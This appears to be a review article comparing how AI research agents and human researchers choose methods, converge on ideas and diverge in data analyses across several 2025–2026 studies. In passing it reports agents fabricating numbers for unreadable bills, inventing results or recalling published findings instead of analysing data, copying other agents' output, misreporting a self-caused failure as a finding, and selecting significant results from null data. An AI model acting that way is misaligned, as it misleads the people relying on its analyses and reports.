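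| Train only on labels the weak model is confident about | Train on the confident half first, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Draw out what the strong model already knows, without outside labels | Find a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that separates better from worse replies, then combine it with the weak labels | 0.93 |
| Train the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one | None of the five | – |

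The agents started with the code for the human-tuned methods, so it isn't surprising that they extended ideas the researchers had also used. They also tried ideas further from the researchers' own. One method, which scored 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model groups similar texts. Wen and colleagues describe it as "alien", though they found the agents' ideas understandable overall.

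Wen and colleagues also report that agents succeeded in many directions they had expected to fail. This is some evidence that human researchers would have chosen differently, since a team with a week to work would probably skip an approach it expected to fail. Ranking the directions before the experiment would have given stronger evidence. They report no entropy for the two human researchers, and two people tuning a fixed list of methods would be too little to calculate a useful one.

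The difference in scores partly reflects how the agents worked. They could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test data. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that scored best. When the researchers applied the best method to other tasks, it still scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on computer code, so luck doesn't explain most of its advantage. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. A human researcher who wanted a general method might have rejected it despite its higher score on chatbot replies.

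### Ten more problems

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) was a follow-up that covered many more projects. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior in small language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). A team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first wrote them a literature survey. The five then proposed methods, trained the small model for about 30 minutes per method, and posted the results to a shared forum and leaderboard.

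Most of the teams working on a given problem settled on the same approach. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute these choices to the dominant literature on each problem.

Pooling all 1,601 methods would hide this pattern. Plain imitation of example answers accounted for 56 percent of them, preference optimization for 28 percent and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, for 14 percent. This mix has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, equivalent to 2.8 equally popular methods. Sycophancy alone had the equivalent of about 1.1 methods. The agents used several methods overall, but mostly chose a different one for each problem.

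Chen and colleagues also tracked how the variety of proposals changed over time, using seven to ten method families for each problem and a moving window of 41 proposals. Most teams narrowed to one family partway through. Those working on privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured) and faithfulness to source documents kept exploring until the end. Even these three had a dominant training method under the coarser classification, so the difference depends partly on how fine the categories are.

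The average team reached about 80 percent of its final score in the first quarter of its run. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining fifth to the later, converged phase and conclude that the exploratory phase was the productive one. However, variety declined only slightly on average, so no sharp boundary separated the two phases. Diminishing returns could also produce this curve. If an agent drew 150 methods at random without learning along the way, and the scores followed an exponential distribution (many poor methods and a few very good ones), its expected best score after the first quarter would already be about 76 percent of its expected best score at the end. The timing of the gains is therefore weak evidence that variety caused them.

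The agents sometimes changed methods after settling on one. On jailbreaks and overconfident answers, they first trained models to imitate good examples, then switched to preference optimization around the midpoint, once it performed better. They also adopted new options quickly. In one sycophancy experiment, Chen and colleagues allowed only imitation training and one additional technique that keeps a model's predictions close to those of its original version. Of the methods that passed the general ability checks, 84 percent used the additional technique.

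### Different openings, the same destination

The two studies reached different conclusions about how long agents with different starting points keep taking different approaches. In the August study, Chen and colleagues had 21 teams work on jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received five ideas, one for each agent.

Teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with one shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 equally popular families out of a possible eight. The human ideas didn't improve the scores either, and the teams without them finished with slightly better scores.

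In April, by contrast, separate openings had preserved variety and raised the score. Differences between the experiments may explain this: the April openings were vague directions, while the August ones were complete proposals, and only the August agents shared a literature survey. The April experiment also had only one team per condition. In another part of the August study, Chen and colleagues found that results varied more between repeats of one condition than between conditions, so comparing two single teams could easily mislead. The August result is better supported, but it covers only one problem.

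The reported entropy measures the variety of methods within each team, so even with 21 teams it doesn't show whether separate runs converge. If all seven teams of one kind ended with the same method family, each team's entropy would be near zero, and so would the entropy of the seven combined. If each ended with a different family, each team's entropy would still be near zero, but the combined entropy would be about log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. Only the second outcome would suggest path dependence. Chen and colleagues label every method by family, so comparing the teams' final families would show whether they converged.

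### What 28 safety researchers proposed

The August study also has the most useful human comparison. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method. They could use AI assistants to find papers and help with writing, but not to supply the main idea. They submitted 30 proposals on seven of the problems.

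For deception, Chen and colleagues print one human proposal next to the agents' best method. Both aim to stop a model from stating something it knows is false when a user pressures it.

| Choice | Human proposal | Agents' best method |
|---|---|---|
| Target answers | The model's own, written under an instruction to be honest | The model's own, written without pressure |
| Training | Imitate those answers, using a small add-on to the model's attention layers | The same |
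| Source of facts | About 1,000 science quiz questions | Lists of capitals, currencies and other common facts, plus 280 general questions |
| Main emphasis | Prompts on which the model had given in to pressure | Pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true |
| Training examples | About 1,000 | 2,000 to 2,600 |

The human and agent proposals share an idea and a training method but differ in data and emphasis. Both cite the same earlier paper on training models to answer consistently, so a shared literature may explain much of the overlap. Chen and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often human and agent proposals are this similar.

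The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the human proposals closed an average of 20 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 85 percent for the best agent methods. But the human researchers never saw any results and couldn't revise their proposals, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

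The agents' first proposals, written before any of them had seen a score, would be a fairer match for the human ones. Classifying the design choices in both sets would show whether agents and people start with the same designs, and letting the 28 researchers run experiments for two days would show whether they also finish with the same designs. The August study did neither, so it has no matched human group to compare with the agents' search.

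Chen and colleagues also tested whether starting from a human proposal helps agents. They launched 30 runs that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups had similar scores, though their methods may still have differed.

### How varied are research ideas from AI?

Most of the agents above got feedback on which methods worked, so they had a good reason to converge. Agents that only propose ideas get no such feedback, so any repetition in their ideas has to come from the model or the prompt.

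Si, Yang and Hashimoto found early evidence of repetition when they compared a language model's ideas with those of more than 100 researchers in language processing. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study as finding that AI ideas could seem novel to judges but were less feasible and limited in variety. The result is now dated, since the study was first posted in 2024 and concerns much older models.

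Xu and colleagues looked for repetition among ideas intended for different people. In a pilot study, they gave Claude Haiku, a small model, the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. Two pairs of researchers received nearly the same direction, in both cases involving measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

A small test can make repetition look rarer than it would be across a whole field, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Among the 24 researchers, two pairs had near-duplicate directions, both within a field. With three fields of eight people each, there were 84 possible within-field pairs, so the rate was about 2.4 percent. At the same rate, each member of a field with 100 researchers would share a near-duplicate direction with two or three others, though an estimate from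 two cases is very rough.

In a larger test with 95 researchers, Xu and colleagues used text embeddings to measure how similar each recommended direction was to its nearest neighbor. With brief profiles, the average similarity was 0.704. It fell to 0.663 with detailed profiles and a choice of the best-fitting direction for each person. When the system also avoided directions close to those already chosen for others, it fell to 0.608, with almost no loss of fit. Better information about each researcher reduced repetition, and coordinating the recommendations reduced it further.

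None of these figures includes directions that the 95 researchers wrote themselves, so there is no human baseline. Xu and colleagues cite a creative writing experiment with one, in which access to AI improved individual stories but made them more alike. But stories have fewer constraints than research proposals, and the writers were people using AI rather than agents working alone.

The newest comparison with human research ideas, by Chen and colleagues, measured novelty instead of variety. Language models with web access rated how far each training method was from published work, on a scale from 1 to 100. The agents' winning method scored 39 on sycophancy, compared with 36 for the human ideas, and 42 on power seeking, compared with 41. When another model rejected proposals that weren't surprising enough, the agents' winning methods scored 64 on sycophancy and 66 on power seeking. By this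 measure, the agents were about as conventional as the human researchers by default but could move further from the literature when required to.

Novelty scores don't measure how varied a set of proposals is. Ten copies of one unusual idea would all score high. Chen and colleagues do not report how similar the 30 human proposals were to one another, or compare that with the similarity among 30 separate agent proposals. That comparison would show directly whether agents repeat themselves more than people do.

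### The order of the work

Agents and people may choose the same method but carry it out differently. The most detailed evidence is a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which compared 48 human workers, three on each of 16 tasks, with four agents (ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands). The tasks came from data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design.

At a broad level, agents and people shared 83.0 percent of their steps. Of the matched steps, 99.8 percent came in the same order, though the tasks probably fixed much of that order. Human workers who used no AI tools had an alignment of 84.0 percent with one another, so at this level people resembled the agents about as much as they resembled other people.

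Agents and people differed much more in their tools. People cleaned data in Excel, built slides in PowerPoint and adjusted designs on screen. Agents wrote programs in 93.8 percent of cases, even for visual work. When four agents designed a company's web page, one drew it with a Python image library, another wrote HTML, and the other two used an image generator and a custom program. A matched step such as "create the page" can therefore describe very different activities.

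The agents' preference for code also affected their results. A person who edits a slide by hand sees every change, but an agent that generates it with code has to open the file to check it. Agents often missed problems that were obvious on screen. When one couldn't read some scanned bills, it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points below those of the human workers. Much better models have since replaced these agents, so the success rates are out of date, but the preference for code may well have lasted.

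How well this comparison applies to research depends on the field. The difference in tools should be smaller in machine learning, where human researchers already write programs for most of their work, and may be larger in fields where people examine specimens, conduct interviews or read archives. The tasks also had a fixed goal and a known end point, whereas a researcher has to decide which question to pursue and when the evidence is sufficient. Two workers who follow nearly the same steps on an assigned task could therefore still plan completely different studies.

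AI tools are also changing how humans work. About a quarter of the human workflows in the 2025 study used at least one AI tool. When people used AI for individual steps, their workflows were 76.8 percent aligned with those of people who worked without it. When they handed over whole tasks, alignment was only 40.3 percent, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging the AI's output. Future comparisons between agents and human researchers will therefore depend on how the humans use AI.

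Agents can also change the order of their work when researchers allow it. In early tests, Wen and colleagues made the agents propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, train the model and analyze the results, in that order. The agents did better without a prescribed sequence. They then tended to check an idea's main assumption with an experiment that needed little compute before committing to full training. Wen and colleagues compare this to how expert researchers work, but they give no step-by-step record of the two human researchers' work to support the comparison.

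### Records of human decisions

Such records are rare because published papers usually leave out what the researchers tried and dropped. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed some of this history from code. Programmers save successive versions of a project as "commits", each recording what changed. Gong and colleagues used language models to group commits into research decisions, such as adding a comparison or replacing part of a method, and required the models to cite actual changes in the code for each decision.

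The resulting data set, ResearchTrails, contains 13,271 decisions from 599 machine-learning projects whose papers appeared at the NeurIPS conference between 2022 and 2025. The median project has 15 decisions. About half of all decisions concern experiments, 39 percent concern the method, and 9 percent are ablations, tests that remove or vary one part of a method to see how much it matters. By the end of the recorded history, 76.3 percent of the decisions were still in effect. Researchers had replaced 12.1 percent and abandoned 11.5 percent without a clear replacement.

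These figures are not directly comparable with records from agents. In the *AutoScientists* runs, agents kept only about one proposed change in ten, but their logs included every attempt. People often save code only after an idea has worked, and some ideas never reach the code at all. The human sample is also selective, because only about 4 percent of the papers Gong and colleagues started with had a usable history, and all of those had been accepted at a major conference. The human researchers probably abandoned far more than 11.5 percent of what they considered.

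Gong and colleagues also tested how well a model could predict the researchers' next decision. They showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, the first one to three decisions of a project and asked for the next one. Another model scored the prediction from 0 to 4, with up to two points for changing the same part of the project as the researchers did and up to two for making the same kind of change. The average score was between 1.26 and 1.45.

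The model made up some of the shortfall when it was given general advice about how research tends to develop. Gong and colleagues wrote this advice from the histories of other projects, and it raised the average across the three conditions from 1.33 to 1.62. Advice written from the same histories with the decisions in scrambled order raised the average only to 1.35. The order of human decisions therefore seems to contain useful information beyond the decisions themselves.

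Still, a score of 1.3 doesn't show that the model chooses differently from human researchers, because each project has only one recorded path. Suppose four next steps are equally reasonable, and the researchers and the model each pick one at random. They will match only a quarter of the time, even though the model chooses exactly as people do. If a match scores 4 and a mismatch scores 0.5, the average will be about 1.4. To interpret the scores, someone would have to show the same unfinished projects to other human researchers and score their predictions the same way. Gong and colleagues' experiments don't include that test.

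Research staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested AI models on their own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in October in which six models attempted 11 of the organization's regular tasks, including drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on response length that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

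In a second round in November, none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra …*. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Epoch's standard describes what good work should contain but not how several employees would approach the same task, so this test has no matched human group either.

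Relying on first attempts seems to conflict with what Anthropic's agents did, which was to test well over a hundred methods on a typical problem. The difference may come from the assignments. Anthropic's agents got a score after every attempt and were told to keep improving it, while a research article or an experimental plan has no such score. Without a score, an agent has to judge for itself whether its first design is good enough. If it usually decides that it is, its initial preferences will have more influence on the finished study.

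## What makes separate AI runs differ or agree?

An agent's initial preferences come from its model, but separate runs of the same model can still end differently. Researchers can mostly only observe such differences between human teams, but with agents they can change one possible cause at a time while keeping the data and the question the same.

### Chance

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible token a probability and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. If a token has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). With only two possible tokens, at 60 and 40 percent, the first one's chance rises to 64 percent at a temperature of 0.7, 79 percent at 0.3, and 100 percent at 0.

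Even at a temperature of 0, two identical requests can produce different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. These tiny changes can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens, and the model then bases everything it writes afterwards on a different text.

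Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much this matters in data analysis. They tested six models at four temperatures with two ways of prompting, and ran each of the 48 combinations ten times. The models had to write code that merged a Canadian province's records of government appointments, identified reappointments, calculated reappointment rates, fitted a regression and drew charts.

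Runs with identical settings sometimes gave different regression results, even at temperature zero. The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander traced mostly to how each program prepared the data. Some programs left out files, read years differently or kept records with no organization name. The way a program broke ties when sorting records could also change which appointment counted as a person's first.

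Chance changed the estimates more often than the conclusion. Most runs found no significant relationship, which matched a human analyst's result. In a few runs where the model received the whole task in one prompt, the t-statistics were large enough to suggest a significant relationship, and some of the differing conclusions came at temperature zero. The models wrote their code without seeing its output, so an agent that could inspect its results might have caught a missing file. But an agent also makes many more choices in a run, and each could vary by chance.

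### How much one fork can matter

A small random difference has a large effect only if it leads to a different number. Gao and Xiao's experiment shows where that happens. They gave 100 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running on Claude Opus 4.6 the same ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. Each agent chose how to measure six features of the market, estimated the average yearly change in each and wrote a report. The agents worked in isolated containers because some agents in trial runs had found and copied others' output.

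For each feature, the table shows the median estimate in percent a year and the interquartile range in percentage points. The next column shows the interquartile ranges among agents that took the same option at the most influential fork, and the last column shows how much of the variance that fork explains.

| Yearly trend in | Median | Interquartile range | Range within one option | Most influential fork | Variance explained |
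|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
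| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59 | Type of measure | 62% |

(The within-option figures for price impact leave out a group of six agents with a range of 6.98.)

The question about trading volume didn't specify whether to measure it in dollars or shares. Agents that measured dollars found a rise of 6.1 percent a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 percent. Both answers can be correct, because dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by their price, and SPY's price rose a great deal over the decade.

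A purely computational choice can also reverse a result. Many agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, the correlation between successive price changes, which should be near zero in an efficient market. A change from −0.10 to −0.05 is an increase in the signed value but a decrease in the absolute value. The median estimate was +1.6 percent a year among agents that used absolute values and −0.6 percent among those that used signed values.

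A single choice accounts for nearly all the variance on only two of the six questions. On market efficiency and the realized spread, no single choice explains as much as a fifth of it. On volatility, one choice explains only 21 percent of the variance, yet the interquartile range shrinks from 0.54 to at most 0.12 among agents that make the same choice. A few extreme estimates probably dominate the variance without affecting the middle half of the estimates.

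### The model

An agent's choices at these forks depended heavily on its model. For market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose a variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long intervals. On three of the questions, 64 to 88 percent of Opus agents used logarithms, compared with 4 to 31 percent of Sonnet agents. The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six questions.

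Mixing models can therefore add variety that repeated runs of one model lack. If the other 13 Sonnet agents all chose variance ratios, the effective number of efficiency measures was 1.5 for the Sonnet runs, one for the Opus runs, and two for the 150 runs combined.

Gao and Xiao also gave the task to 35 Codex agents running on two OpenAI models. The two companies' agents agreed closely where the measure was fairly standard. For the quoted spread, both groups had a median trend of −6.2 percent a year. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The interquartile range for volume was therefore only 1.7 points among Codex agents. A researcher who used only Codex could have concluded that the question left little room for disagreement.

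Models can also produce different results when the quantity to estimate is fixed in advance. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) specified that quantity for each of three questions: the soccer question about red cards and skin color; whether AI tools slow programmers down, using data from a randomized trial; and whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely. The agents ran on two Claude models and two Qwen models from Alibaba.

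Estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that passed a validity check. The agents differed in how many variables they controlled for, which regression they used, how they calculated standard errors and how they combined election years. On the soccer and programming questions, models given the same instructions could differ substantially in how often they found support for the hypothesis.

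In pilot runs, some agents invented results or recalled the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the full record of every run for validity and reject those with serious faults, such as fabricated output or the wrong quantity. It approved 3,303 of 4,946 runs, or 67 percent. It rejected 48 percent of the runs by Qwen3 Coder but only 18 percent of the runs by Sonnet 4.5 itself. Sonnet may have done better work, but the auditor may also have favored analyses like its own.

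### What the prompt asks for

Bertran and colleagues also tested five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. A fourth asked the agent to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, and a fifth openly encouraged it to search for a significant result. The share of runs reporting support was higher with the fifth prompt than with the one that called the hypothesis implausible, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible changed the share only modestly.

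The prompts also changed how many runs passed the check. The auditor rejected 21 to 23 percent of runs under the first three prompts, but 53 and 57 percent under the two that asked for support. This makes approved runs harder to compare. If 60 of 100 runs report support and an auditor rejects 57, the support rate among the remaining 43 could be from 7 to 100 percent, depending on which runs it rejects. Comparing support rates before and after the check, as Bertran and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than looking at approved runs alone.

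Prompts can also make runs agree. None of Gao and Xiao's agents averaged relative changes, although most human teams had, and the wording of the instructions may be why. The models' own tendencies could also explain it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because it used only one version of the instructions.

### Prior beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's conclusions change when its prompt describes a researcher's beliefs but doesn't ask for a particular result. They used four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs, each described in a short paragraph, and gave both the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously.

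Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds. It kept the full history of earlier rounds in its context and could use those results to decide what to try next. At the end, it selected one of its 100 analyses as its final report. Twenty agents did this for each combination of persona and question, producing 160 reports. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of them. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields checked a sample of 40 reports without knowing that agents had written them, and a majority of reviewers approved 31.

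Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew over the ten rounds, and grew again when they chose what to report. On immigration, the two groups' reported effects differed by 0.020, meaning two percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. In the human many-analysts study, teams that favored immigration differed from teams that opposed it by 0.028, so the gap between the agents was 72 percent as large as the human gap.

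Part of the separation came from how the agents measured immigration. Analyses of flows (new arrivals) tended to give positive effects, while analyses of stocks (immigrants already in a country) tended to give negative ones. Pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows that anti-immigration agents had.

The agents also interpreted similar results differently. An anti-immigration agent described a small negative effect as consistent evidence of less support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent attributed a nearly identical effect to differences between countries and decided to control for them. Across all the analyses, that control made positive results less likely, so the agent was looking for a reason to doubt the result without knowing what the next analysis would show.

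To test whether the two groups would differ without a real effect, Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes. The groups still differed by 0.008, or 40 percent of the original gap, and this difference can only have come from the agents' choices.

The growing gap resembles path dependence, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The belief stayed in the prompt throughout, so it could have influenced each round separately. If early results had locked the agents in, the gap would have remained even if the experimenters had removed or reversed the belief halfway through.

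### Why a second experiment found no shift

Alizadeh and colleagues also gave agents an anti-immigration belief. They used the same question and largely the same survey data and found no detectable change in estimates or verdicts, though the two experiments differed in several ways. In the third experiment in the table, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*) repeated the design of Miao and colleagues with newer models.

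| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Gunsilius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna |
| Beliefs compared | For and against immigration | Against immigration and none | For and against immigration |
| Procedure | Ten rounds, with all earlier results in context | A written plan, then one continuous analysis | Ten rounds, with all earlier results in context |
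| Estimate compared | One analysis selected from 100 | Average of all analyses in a run | One analysis selected from 100 |
| Shift toward the belief | Large | Not detectable | Large for Sonnet 4.6, absent for the other two |

The choice of beliefs could explain some of the conflict. If two opposing beliefs move estimates equally far in opposite directions, comparing one of them with a neutral prompt will show only half the gap between them. Alizadeh and colleagues made the same one-sided comparison among human teams and also found a modest difference. The third of teams most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for the middle third.

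Averaging all the analyses in a run also hides selection, because an agent can emphasize a more extreme result without changing the average. Selection should still affect the verdicts, which moved slightly toward the belief. That shift could be chance, but 20 runs per condition are too few to rule out a real effect.

The rounds may matter because a belief has to influence what an agent does after it sees a result. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the groups barely differed in the first round. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write a research plan before any analysis, which may have kept them closer to that starting point. But they weren't tied to their plans, and Claude Code had plenty of opportunity to explore because it ran about 2.6 times as many analyses as its plans implied.

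The repeat experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues suggests instead that the gap between agents with opposing beliefs depends on the model. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones, close to the original result. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in the direction of its belief. The procedure still included ten rounds, retained history and the selection of one analysis, so these features are not enough to produce a gap in every model.

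Gunsilius and colleagues also found that the data file Miao and colleagues had released assigned some respondents to the wrong country. These errors don't explain the original finding. With Sonnet 4.6, the average gap between the two groups' z-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error) was −4.5 on corrected data and −3.8 on the released file. The original paper's text gives the gap as −5.7, but one of its figures implies −4.2.

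A change in the models is therefore the most likely reason for the conflict, though nobody has tested the models in between. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap using Codex with GPT-5.4, and Alizadeh and colleagues found none with GPT-5.5. Either the newer model was less responsive to a stated belief, or the simpler procedure gave the belief less chance to affect the results. Running GPT-5.5 through the ten rounds would show which explanation is right.

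### Agents that look for the clearest result

An agent that resists a stated belief can still favor some results over others. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated data from a job program that had no effect on anything and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 data sets. Two stronger models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 88 percent and 54 percent of cases. An analysis chosen in advance would normally find a significant effect in 5 percent.

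This habit can make separate runs agree. In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues wrote to GPT-6-Luna as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank and asked for the most compelling finding about immigration and welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six policy questions, found negative effects on all of them, and chose support for the unemployed because it had the clearest negative estimate. Thirteen of 20 repeat runs led with that analysis, as did 11 of 20 runs for a group that wanted less immigration. The two groups wanted opposite answers, but the runs for both had the same results to choose from.

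To find out how much the choice depended on those results, Gunsilius and colleagues gave new runs random subsets of 16 of the 46 countries. The agent chose the original analysis in 79 of 500 runs when that analysis looked at least as significant in the subset as in the full data, and in 32 of 500 when it looked less significant. Runs on the full data all share whatever chance patterns it contains, so they agree partly because of those patterns.

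The 500 runs in each group also provide a correction. If u is the original p-value, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of runs that choose the analysis when it looks favorable and when it doesn't, the corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

With u = 0.0123, a₁ = 0.158 and a₀ = 0.064, the formula gives 0.030. The result is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than the agent reported. The formula assumes that an agent selects in much the same way on a small subset as on the full data. That assumption may fail if some effects are visible only in a large sample.

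The tendency to favor statistically significant results varies with the task as well as the model. When asked for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to choose on that basis, and its choices didn't detectably depend on significance. On the simulated job program, the same model reported significant effects 74 percent of the time.

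### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a different way to judge a selected result, by comparing it with other analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data. A p-value measures how unusual a result would be across repeated samples if the analysis stayed the same and there were no real effect. Their m-value, short for "multiverse value", keeps the data fixed and measures how unusual the result is across analyses. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set,

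m = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀) }

If 10 percent of the analyses in the set give a result at least as low as the reported one, m is 0.2. A small m means that the reported result lies near one end of the set.

To build the set, Miao and colleagues ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas, and kept every analysis that passed review, including those the agents did not select. This procedure, which they call the Agentic Bootstrap, produced 4,392 analyses for about $100. The middle 95 percent had z-statistics between −5.3 and 2.9. One human team's analysis, with a z-statistic of −12.2, had an m-value of 0.03, which corresponds to about 66 agent analyses with results at least as negative.

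Of the human analyses, 13.5 percent had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected if people chose at random from the agents' set. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But a small m-value can also mean that a researcher used a method agents rarely try. About 80 percent of the human analyses used methods that appeared in the agents' set, so the rest might look extreme for that reason alone.

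The reference set also depends on its model and prompts. The human results ranked almost identically when the set was rebuilt with GPT-5.4 (a correlation of 0.93), which is reassuring for models of that generation. Newer models that ignore the personas might produce a narrower set, which would make the same human result look more extreme. The set also contains less information than its 4,392 analyses suggest, because they came from about 60 runs and each run built on its own earlier results.

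A large m-value doesn't rule out selection either. For GPT-6-Luna's finding about the unemployed, Gunsilius and colleagues built a reference set of 811 analyses from 60 runs. About 12 percent had a z-statistic at least as low as the reported one, giving an m-value of 0.23. The finding was ordinary among the analyses other runs had tried, even though the agent had picked it for its clear result. If most runs select in the same way, a selected result looks typical.

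### Reading other agents' work

The runs in these experiments had no contact with one another. Gao and Xiao added contact in two further stages. First, two AI reviewers commented on each agent's report, and the agent revised it. Then each agent saw the five highest-rated reports and revised its own again.

The reviews led to many changes but little agreement. Between the first two stages, 42 percent of agents changed a measure, yet the interquartile range changed by less than 11 percent on every question. On market efficiency, 39 percent of agents moved toward the median and 43 percent moved away. The reviews criticized one report at a time, so they gave agents reasons to change without pointing them all in the same direction.

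Agents copied measures from the top-rated reports. On market efficiency, 71 percent of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio used in the top reports. Within the measures that agents converged on, the interquartile range fell by 80 to 99 percent.

Most agents switched their measure of trading volume, but they switched in both directions, so the group stayed split. Of those that had measured volume in dollars, 87 percent changed to shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares changed to dollars. If 90 agents began with dollars and 60 with shares, about 52 would have ended with dollars and 98 with shares. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were largely imitating the reports. The volume result supports this, since a good argument for either measure should have moved agents mainly one way.

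All the agents went through the stages in the same order, so no group revised its work a second time without seeing the top reports. Some changes might have happened without them, but a second revision without them is unlikely to have narrowed the range within a measure so sharply, given how little the first revision narrowed it. The human finance teams also agreed more after a similar process.

Agents can also influence one another while they are still forming an idea. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and turn each discussion into one research proposal. For every type of group, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics and compared the proposals using the Vendi score. The comparison shows both whether separate teams end up with similar ideas and how a team's organization affects those ideas.

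Groups of agents playing early-career researchers, with nobody in charge, produced the most varied proposals (a score of 8.1). Groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied (4.7), though their proposals had somewhat higher quality ratings. Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to a combination of expertise and hierarchy, since agents may defer to a senior colleague. In groups of equals, however, agents playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals than those playing junior ones. Groups that mixed senior, mid-career and junior roles also produced fairly varied proposals, so a hierarchy doesn't always narrow the ideas.

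These comparisons changed both the agents' roles and their relationships. The closest test of contact itself varied which agents could communicate, and more densely connected groups converged sooner. Within a single discussion, though, ideas became more varied from round to round even as the group settled on a general direction. Discussion can therefore add detail and variety to one team's idea while separate teams still arrive at similar proposals.

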